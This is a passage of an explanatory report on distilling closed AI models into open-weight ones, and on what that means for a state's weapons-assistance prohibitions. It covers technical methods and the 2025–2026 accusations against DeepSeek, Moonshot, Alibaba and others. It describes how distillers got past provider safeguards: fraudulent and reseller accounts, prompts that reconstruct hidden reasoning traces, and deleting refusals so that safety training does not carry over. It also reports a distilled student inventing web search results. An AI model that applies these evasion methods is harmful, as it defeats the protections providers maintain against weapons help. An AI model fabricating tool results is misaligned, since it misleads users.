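# Distillation of closed AI models into open-weight models, and what it means for a state's compliance with weapons-assistance prohibitions

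## How the answers of a closed model can train an open one

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies mostly use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, which is uncontroversial. It becomes a matter for governments when the teacher is a closed model, which its developer (the provider) keeps on its own machines and lets others query, and the student is an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download, run and alter. The student gains some of the teacher's capabilities, and nobody controls how it is used once it is published. Since January 2025, American companies and officials have said that Chinese developers distill closed models into open-weight ones on a large scale.

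Suppose states agreed that AI systems must not help anyone make weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. A state could enforce that rule on its own companies, yet a model published abroad could still provide the forbidden help, having trained partly on answers those companies had sold. How likely that is, and who would be responsible, depends first on how the training works.

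### Weights, and what publishing them does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation depends on numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. After training, they encode practically all of the model's abilities. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 72 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 145 gigabytes and can be copied onto many laptops.

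Customers of a closed model never receive this file. Their software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an interface called an API. Every request and answer passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can filter the text, check who holds the account, close the account, or withdraw the model altogether. Providers also train the model to refuse certain requests. Together, these measures are the model's safeguards.

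Publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's control over it. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer has no account to close and no traffic to inspect. They can also train it further, for instance until it stops refusing requests. The developer can take the file off its website, but it can't delete the copies, and anyone who has one can upload it again. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that once a distilled model's weights are open, its capabilities spread beyond any single government's control. Anthropic sells closed models, including Claude, and has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is still true that published weights can't be recalled.

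### Imitating answers

The simplest method requires access to a provider's API, an existing model to serve as the student, and enough computing power for fine-tuning, a comparatively short round of further training on a model that already works. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) assumes that a distiller has only these resources. The developer sends the API a large set of prompts, stores the answers and trains the student on the prompt-answer pairs. Jiang's experiments used 10,000 prompts (3,000 on competition mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 open-ended requests), with an open model from Alibaba standing in for the closed teacher, and the student was trained on the full set three times. The student was already a competent model, which is realistic because a few thousand answers can improve such a model but would do very little for an untrained one.

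The training itself comes down to a single quantity, the next-token loss. Write x for the prompt, y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p_θ for the probabilities that the student computes with its current weights θ. The loss on one pair is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T.

The training program goes through the teacher's answer one token at a time. At each point it gives the student the prompt and the teacher's answer so far, and looks up the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher produced next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, 0.7 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The program adds up the penalties, shifts the student's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this with the next batch of prompts and answers. After enough rounds,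 the student tends to continue a similar prompt as the teacher would have.

The formula does not account for whether an answer is true, so the student learns the teacher's mistakes too. Developers therefore filter the answers. When a task has a checkable answer, they can request several attempts and keep the correct ones. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice, called rejection sampling, as common for reasoning tasks.

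Developers have imitated closed models in this way since the first commercial chatbots. Jiang cites Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, small open models from 2023 that learned much of their skill from the outputs of closed ones. Stanford trained Alpaca on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

### Imitating the working

Newer models write out step-by-step working, called the reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. A developer who can obtain the trace trains on it with the same formula, except that y becomes much longer. The student learns far more from the trace than from the answer alone. If the answer to a mathematics problem is "42", a student trained only on the answer has a token or two to imitate and nothing to show how to reach it. With the working included, the student also trains on each intermediate step. When Jiang removed the working from the teacher's answers, the student scored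 31.4% on a set of competition problems, compared with 67.8% when the working was left in. Its programming did not suffer, presumably because a finished program already shows the logic behind it.

Providers know this, and several hide the reasoning trace. OpenAI did so with o1, the reasoning model it announced in September 2024. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) describes the smaller o1-mini as giving customers only a summary of its reasoning. A developer can try to get around this by prompting the model to expand the summary into full steps, or by giving it a finished answer and asking for the reasoning that might have led there. Anthropic reports prompts of the second kind in one of the campaigns it alleges. The reconstructed reasoning may differ from what the model actually did, but this hardly matters for training if the steps are sound and lead to the right answer.

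### Imitating the use of tools

An agent is a model that carries out a task by issuing a command to other software (to run a test, open a file or search for a phrase, for example), reading the result and issuing the next command. Each session also leaves a text record, and the customer usually has all of it, because the tools run on the customer's side. The developer fine-tunes the student on this record, usually computing the loss only on the tokens the teacher wrote, since the student needs to learn which commands to give but doesn't need to predict what the tools will return.

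A similar case appears in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents that ran in The Straits Times in November 2026. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had OpenAI's GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. Anthropic also lists coding and tool use among the main targets of the campaigns it describes. These records probably matter more for a rule about cyberattacks than any collection of answers to questions, because breaking into a network takes a long sequence of commands and corrections.

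### The teacher as grader

In reinforcement learning, the developer has the student attempt a task several times, then sends each attempt to the teacher with a rubric and gets back a score. Training makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Formally, the developer looks for the weights θ that maximise the average of r(x, y), where r is the teacher's score for the student's own answer y to task x. Anthropic says that one group of accounts used Claude as a grader in this way, and that distillers also have closed models write tens of thousands of tasks for a student to practise on.

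When the teacher grades the student's solutions instead of supplying its own, the teacher's solutions need never appear in the training data, so a developer could honestly deny having copied them. If the teacher is a competent judge, the student could also, in principle, become better than the teacher at the task itself, because judging a solution is often easier than finding one. Huang and colleagues argue that a distilled student can never surpass its teacher, which is plausible for imitation but less certain for grading. How often students surpass the models that grade them is an empirical question.

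### Text in place of probabilities

The technique is usually called distillation, the name Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave it in 2015. In its classical form, the developer owns both models and can read the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, as well as the text it produces. The developer trains the student to match all of these probabilities. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p_θ(v) is the student's, the loss at one position is − Σᵥ q(v) log p_θ(v), summed over all tokens v.

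Given the text "Swallow the tablet with some", the teacher might assign a probability of 0.7 to "water", 0.2 to "food", 0.01 to "milk" and practically zero to "gravel". In classical distillation, the student learns from all four probabilities at that one position. An API customer usually receives only the chosen word, such as "water", so the formula reduces to the next-token loss given earlier, in which the observed token counts as 1 and every other token as 0. Repeating the query would slowly reveal the other probabilities, since "food" would come up about one time in five, but a long answer has far too many possible continuations for this to be practical.

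Text provides less information per query than full probabilities do, but it is easier to use. Text from any model can train any other, whereas matching full probabilities requires the two models to share a vocabulary, or someone to map one vocabulary onto the other. A provider that withholds its probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient but does not prevent it.

### What the student does not receive

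None of these methods gives the developer the teacher's weights. The student has its own architecture and weights, often far fewer weights than the teacher. It ends up behaving like the teacher on the kinds of prompts it trained on, but may behave differently on others.

The student does not receive the teacher's training data itself either, but models repeat parts of what they trained on. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted the open model OLMo 2 a million times with only the marker that opens a user's turn, then searched the model's published fine-tuning data for the closest match to each output. Some outputs were near copies, including an arithmetic question that differed from the original only in its wrong answer options. A base model trained on text extracted in this way regained a meaningful part of the original model's performance.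 The paper concludes that distillation is in part indirect training on the teacher's own data. The study covers only open models, and its method requires control over the raw input, which customers of a closed model normally lack, so the size of the effect for closed models is unknown.

Distillation does not copy the provider's filters and account checks, which are separate programs on the provider's servers. Refusal training can partly carry over, because it is part of the teacher's weights and shows in the outputs whenever the teacher declines a request. The open model will learn some of this tendency to refuse unless its developer deletes the refusals from the training set. Anthropic considers it unlikely that illicitly distilled models retain the safeguards, but offers no measurements to support this.

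### A case from Shanghai

The *O1 Replication Journey* paper, which a group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University finished in November 2024, is an example in the Reuters review. It is useful because the group openly described what it had done. The group trained two student models, which accounts of the paper tend to treat as one.

One was a mathematics model that Huang and colleagues built from Qwen2.5-Math-72B. They took a collection of Olympiad-level problems and removed those that depended on a picture, asked for a proof or lacked a labelled answer. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the existing solutions to be longer and more detailed, and a first round of fine-tuning on these got the student used to the format. A second round used long chains of reasoning that the group had obtained by prompting o1. The student then solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational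 Mathematics Examination, against 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. It therefore surpassed o1-preview, as the paper's title claims, but by only one problem. *Scaling of Search and Learning* takes o1-mini to have been the actual teacher, and if so, the student scored well below its teacher. The results also don't include a score for the student before training, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 13 problems it solved because of OpenAI's model.

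Reuters describes the other student model. The group picked about 5,000 of the o1 answers in which the model reviews and corrects its own work. GPT-4o mini translated them into Chinese, producing a bilingual set of 10,750 pairs, and the group fine-tuned the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on it. All of the training material was mathematical, but the tests were on other subjects.

| What the test measures | Before | After |
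|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions from Auto-J, rated by experts | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Open-ended questions from LIMA, rated by experts | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Short factual questions, English (SimpleQA) | 10.58 | 10.41 |
| Short factual questions, Chinese (Chinese SimpleQA) | 47.08 | 45.76 |
| General factual questions, Chinese (ChineseFactEval) | 69.08 | 62.65 |
| Questions with a false premise (ChineseFactEval) | 89.70 | 92.65 |
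| Safety (Flames) | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Safety (DiaSafety) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Safety (WildSafety) | 92.0 | 86.5 |

The student seems to have learned a way of working but no new facts. It planned and structured its answers better and was harder to mislead, but its factual accuracy stayed flat or declined, partly because it began inventing the results of web searches it could not perform. The ratings are limited evidence, since three experts scored only 100 answers. The group also did not train a comparison model on long answers from another source, so it is unclear whether o1 in particular made the difference or whether any careful, lengthy material would have had the same effect. On WildSafety, the student failed 11 more questions out of 200, although nobody had tried to make it less cautious. Huang and colleagues attribute this drop to the absence of safety examples in the training set.

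### Permitted uses and the providers' terms

A company can distil its own model without anyone's permission. Anthropic's post, though otherwise a complaint, describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method and notes that leading developers routinely turn their large models into smaller ones for customers. China's official policy supports distillation for industrial uses, in a package on AI in manufacturing that eight government agencies published in January 2026. According to Reuters, however, government documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

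The restrictions come from the providers' terms of use. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts the training of competing systems without its permission. Anthropic also offers no commercial access in China, or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The same prompts and answers may therefore be permitted or forbidden depending on who sends the prompts and for what purpose. The restrictions would seem to cover a developer of rival chatbots, but not a bank that uses a closed model's answers to train a small program for sorting its own mail. The Shanghai group evidently had the terms in mind when it wrote, in a footnote to its paper, that the distillation was strictly for research and would not be disclosed in full.

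Distillation that breaks a provider's terms or access limits is unauthorised, but not necessarily unlawful. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal, while American officials have told their Chinese counterparts that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. Terms of use are a contract with the account holder and do not bind a third party who later finds the answers in a public dataset. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

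### A prohibition between states

Unlike a provider's terms, which protect its business, a weapons-assistance prohibition would be a rule between states to protect everyone else. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, proposes that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign, urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, but as of December 2026 no binding agreement of this kind appears to exist. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November President Trump announced "joint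 guardrails" with Xi Jinping, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that negotiators would struggle to point to existing national practice in the areas where the potential harm is gravest. A state that did sign would have to ensure that the models under its jurisdiction did not give prohibited help, but it could hardly read every conversation itself. Since every request crosses the provider's servers, the state would most likely comply by requiring the provider to train refusals, run filters and check accounts. Those safeguards work at the API, so they don't cover a student model running on someone else's computer.

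## What companies and governments have alleged since 2025

The public dispute began with DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model it built R1 on, cost about $5.6 million, far less than American companies were spending. Within days of R1's release, DeepSeek's app was the top free download for iPhones.

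OpenAI then said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was one of the companies it had investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke on Fox News of "substantial evidence". Neither OpenAI nor Sacks made the evidence public, and DeepSeek did not reply at the time.

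In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which called it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to build its model. The report offered little independent evidence. It relied heavily on OpenAI, which had told the committee that DeepSeek employees got around the protections on OpenAI's models to extract reasoning.

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when Nature published its peer-reviewed account of R1. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues write that they trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. In their exchange with the referees,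 they also denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI.

The method DeepSeek describes makes the denial plausible. DeepSeek gave the base model problems with checkable answers, rewarded it for correct ones, and found that it developed long step-by-step reasoning without any examples to imitate. Other groups have since obtained similar results with smaller models. But DeepSeek could still have used a teacher model. It also fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, which DeepSeek says came mostly from its own models. The referees could judge the method but could not check where those examples came from, because DeepSeek has not published them.

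### The companies' reports of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the same House committee in a memorandum that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party resellers, and that the employees had written programs to collect answers for distillation. The same month, according to Lawfare, Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

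In a much more specific post on 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Beijing company behind the Kimi models) and MiniMax (a Shanghai developer) of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is presumably one request and its answer. The accounts broke Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China, and many of them belonged to services that resell access to American models. The table shows what Anthropic reported about each company.

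| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic linked them to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
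| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, which had started the controversy, for less than one per cent. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax switched almost half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is good evidence that the accounts belonged to someone who wanted the latest model's answers in bulk, since ordinary customers rarely switch that fast.

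None of the three companies had answered the accusation or replied to journalists when TechInformed reported it. Much of the public reaction was unsympathetic to Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that the company had agreed five months earlier to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. This is relevant to whether Anthropic deserves sympathy, but not to whether its figures are right. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit, which is more relevant to the figures because a court would have given the accused companies a chance to examine the logs. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners appears to have done so.

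### What a provider can and can't see

A provider has the text of each prompt and answer, along with the time, account, payment method and network address. From these it can often tell that many accounts belong together, and sometimes who operates them. It can also judge their likely purpose. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like an effort to produce training data.

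A provider doesn't know what happens to an answer after it leaves the provider's servers. The recipient may train a model on it, discard it after a quality check, use it to test an existing model, or sell it to someone else. If the recipient trains on it, the provider doesn't know which model was trained or how much that model improved. A company may also use Claude heavily just to write its own software. American security agencies later said that MiniMax had both used Claude to write software and distilled it.

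Anthropic claims both that rivals collected answers and that those answers explain the quality of the rivals' models. The two claims need different evidence. Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but the only evidence it offers is traffic, which can't establish this. It also has a commercial and political interest in the second claim, which it uses to argue for tighter controls on chip exports.

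Volume is not much of a guide either. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a trivial amount of text for the first and longest stage of training a large model, which uses trillions of tokens, but they look substantial next to the 800,000 examples in R1's fine-tuning stage. Anthropic did not say when the exchanges took place, so nobody can tell which DeepSeek model they could have helped.

### From company complaint to government accusation

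The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he was concerned that the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Kratsios also argued that the campaigns can strip out protections, but he was referring to those meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", not those meant to prevent help with weapons.

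Tom's Hardware reports that in June Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accusing Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. Alibaba was the largest Chinese company Anthropic had yet named, and its alleged traffic over about three months exceeded the total Anthropic had attributed to the other three companies. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, describes the individual requests as innocuous and points out that existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation.

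In July 2026, US Commerce Department officials also objected privately to the collection of American models' output, at a meeting with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. This account comes from an anonymous American official. If it is accurate, the Chinese government has known of the complaint since at least that meeting.

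### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, also called parameters, on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion of them, making it one of the largest that a Chinese developer has released. Its results in programming and reasoning attracted attention around the world.

On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot on X of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, to build K3. Hamit (2026) reported the details for the Anadolu Agency. Kratsios said the government had information indicating this, and that the company had built an internal platform for distillation. He also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 processors, which the US government restricts, and of using similar ones in Thailand. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a heist. The day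 before Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions for such conduct.

Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had been used to train K3, as Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, objected on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that other experts called the accusation political and reckless, and pointed out that a model's output is not under copyright.

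Xian's dates need some correction. K3's launch is usually dated to 16 July, which makes little difference. The more important correction is that 1 July was when Fable 5 returned to the market. Anthropic had published the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, on 9 June, and American export controls then temporarily restricted access to the company's most advanced models. It is not known whether Moonshot obtained answers from Fable 5 before the restriction, but if it did, it had up to five weeks to use them.

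Even the shorter interval rules out less than Xian suggests. Developers first pretrain a large model to give it general abilities, then post-train it to refine its performance on particular tasks. Pretraining a model of K3's size takes months, so nobody could have completed it with Fable's help in 15 days. Post-training takes much less time, and another model's answers are most useful at that stage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution draws this distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), though he is discussing future releases, not K3. Moonshot could have pretrained K3 over the spring and used Fable's answers in the last weeks of post-training.

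Collecting the answers would not have taken long. The campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged at least 300,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, a company could gather more than four million in 15 days, and the 10,000 answers that Jiang used in his distillation experiments in less than an hour. MiniMax's rapid switch to a new Claude model suggests that a company with a working distillation system can start distilling a new model almost at once. Filtering the answers, training on them and testing the result would take longer. Two weeks seems short for that on a model this large, but not impossible.

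No American official appears to have published a direct answer to the timing objection. In September the security agencies repeated that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but did not say when. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, provides some support. Its introduction says that one case of illicit distillation involved Fable or the related Mythos models, so someone distilled a model of this class during that period, but it does not name the company.

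Moonshot had not publicly responded when Hamit reported Kratsios's claim. It later told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. That denial doesn't rule out that Moonshot trained on some of Claude's answers and considers them unimportant.

The timing makes it very unlikely that Fable 5 was the main source of K3's abilities. Fable could still have contributed near the end of training, and Moonshot could have been querying older Claude models for a year or more. Reports that K3 calls itself Claude don't settle whether Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs. The list of K3's post-training data would settle that question, but Moonshot has not published it.

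### The September advisory

The most detailed accusation is a joint advisory that three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published on 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, CISA protects civilian networks and the FBI investigates espionage, so they may have had sources of information that no AI company has. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, using resellers and pools of shared subscriptions. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

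The agencies list the American models each company used and the skills it wanted. DeepSeek sought legal work, drafting and agent functions, among other skills. Moonshot sought software engineering and mathematics, and Alibaba sought customer-service dialogue, image creation and programming. StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models to improve the coding of its Step 4 model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop step-by-step reasoning. The skills listed for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun do not include biology, chemistry or weapons. Programming by agents, the listed skill most relevant to cyberattacks, appears repeatedly.

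The dates in the section on DeepSeek cannot all be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Of the twelve, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available by then. Claude 3.7 followed in February 2025, the previews of Gemini 2.5 in the spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 appeared in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after the stated period ended. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI has not sold models under those names, which probably refer to versions of GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o.

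Part of the problem is resolved if the agencies used R1 and V3 as names for whole families of models. DeepSeek released a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 later in the year. It could have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help train the final V3.2, which came out in December, but then "mid-2025" is wrong. This reading also doesn't explain the reference to R1, whose last update appears to have been the one in May, before GPT-5 existed. The agencies give no explanation, and DeepSeek could not have used GPT-5, which came out in August, to train the original R1, which it published in January.

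The allegation against MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies say that MiniMax distilled Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google did not release Gemini 3 Pro until November. The claim could be true of M2.1, which followed in December. The models that the agencies say Moonshot distilled include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence, so training on its output requires no access to OpenAI's servers.

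The agencies may have seen a list of the models that each company's software could call and treated every model on it as a teacher. This is a guess, but it would explain why these entries mix old and new models, language models and image generators, and closed and open models. It would also mean that the agencies had good evidence of access but much weaker evidence about training.

They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 had already said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. The report did not mention distillation from American models as a cost, and the two sides dispute that omission.

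The six companies could have distilled American models on a large scale even if the errors in the advisory show that its lists were compiled carelessly, and the agencies may be withholding evidence to protect their sources. But a government could not use the advisory to show that a particular open-weight model was distilled from a particular closed one.

### Beijing's replies

*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that representatives of the six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Within a day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*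 (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, objects that the agencies published no evidence. The objection is fair at least about DeepSeek, since the only footnote in the agencies' passage on the company refers to its own technical report.

In its reply, the ministry denies that the companies did what Washington alleges and argues that it would not have been wrong if they had. The second argument, which recurs in the official record, including at Chengdu, applies whether or not the allegations are true. It is legally the stronger of the two because distillation is not in itself illegal, but it is weaker as a defence of fraudulent accounts, which the spokesperson's published remarks do not address.

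China has made a counter-accusation. In July its Ministry of Commerce said that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The ministry repeated the charge in September, and ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* quotes the claim that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". The charge is probably true to some extent, because Chinese open-weight models are popular with American developers. But the conduct is somewhat different, because DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly permits distillation, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict it.

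A case between two American companies better supports the charge of a double standard. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination, in his own lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI mentioned the admission when it announced in August that it would withdraw its models from the programming tool Cursor. Musk is the only head of a large AI developer in this record to have made such an admission. The security agencies nevertheless list xAI's Grok only as a victim.

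### What Chinese developers have written themselves

A November 2026 Reuters review of Chinese documents showed how developers themselves describe their use of American models. A research paper can identify which answers were used to train which model, which is evidence that a provider lacks.

Besides the two projects from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, The Straits Times describes an April 2025 paper from Alibaba. Researchers there used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers and trained smaller Qwen models on them. Other documents show companies selling software that automates the process and hiring people to prepare the material. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because a developer pays once for an American model's answer to a hard question and can then reuse it repeatedly in training. Alibaba,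 the university and Meituan did not respond to Reuters.

The review shows that training on American models' answers is common in China and that respectable researchers do it openly. The documents it describes do not confirm the accusations about secret campaigns. The papers mostly concern GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, which were no longer the best models by 2026, and the student models were usually small or specialised. A published paper about a small Qwen model doesn't show how Alibaba trained its flagship. No public source yet links any of the account networks Anthropic describes to the training data of a named flagship model.

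Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have reasons to favour their own account, and the traffic figures don't show which is right.

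### Around and after the Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The Reuters review had appeared just before, and a new American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect the same day. According to The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two leaders spoke publicly about trade, farming, Iran and relations in general. The article reports no public remarks about distillation, although the leaders may have discussed it privately.

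A week later Reuters published new claims from people close to the Chinese developers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. One source partly blamed the American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.AI had relied on answers from American models enough to affect its schedule. That would be stronger evidence of dependence than any count of exchanges. But the source is anonymous, Z.AI did not immediately comment, and the new chip rule also threatened to delay the model. Z.AI had also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, three days before the report.

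In the German version of the story, cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*, an insider also says that Moonshot now increasingly distils models from Google and Meta because Claude and ChatGPT have become harder to access. Reuters could not reach Google or Meta for comment. According to the same report, Anthropic's latest total, from September, is nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it links to suspected distillation, about twelve times the figure it published in February. Part of the increase may be due to better detection and to Anthropic now counting more companies, including Z.AI as well as Alibaba and Moonshot.

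OpenAI has said it stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. When VOA reviewed the dispute on 3 December, Moonshot still attributed K3's gains to the model's architecture.

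## Three views on who should act

Most of the accusations remain unproven, but governments have to decide what to do about distillation. Some people want providers and their governments to stop other developers from training on closed models' answers. Others consider distillation ordinary and the charge against China overstated. A smaller group would judge an open-weight model by what it can do, regardless of its training data.

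Few people want to ban distillation itself. The NSA, CISA and the FBI accept in their September advisory that it is a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) quotes Kratsios as calling its legitimate use a "vital part" of creating open models. People disagree about which state should act. It could be the provider's state, which has jurisdiction over the company that runs the closed model, or the releasing state, which has jurisdiction over the developer that publishes the distilled model.

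### Stop the outflow at its source

The case for acting at the provider's end runs as follows.

1. The provider's state keeps dangerous help out of reach through the safeguards that its companies run on closed models.
2. A developer who trains a student on a closed model's answers can give it some of the teacher's dangerous capabilities.
3. The student is unlikely to keep the safeguards, and once its weights are public no government can control who uses it.
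4. Companies that distil closed models on a large scale get access by deception, which providers can hinder but can't deter on their own.
5. Providers must therefore block unauthorised distillation, and governments must help them and punish the companies responsible.

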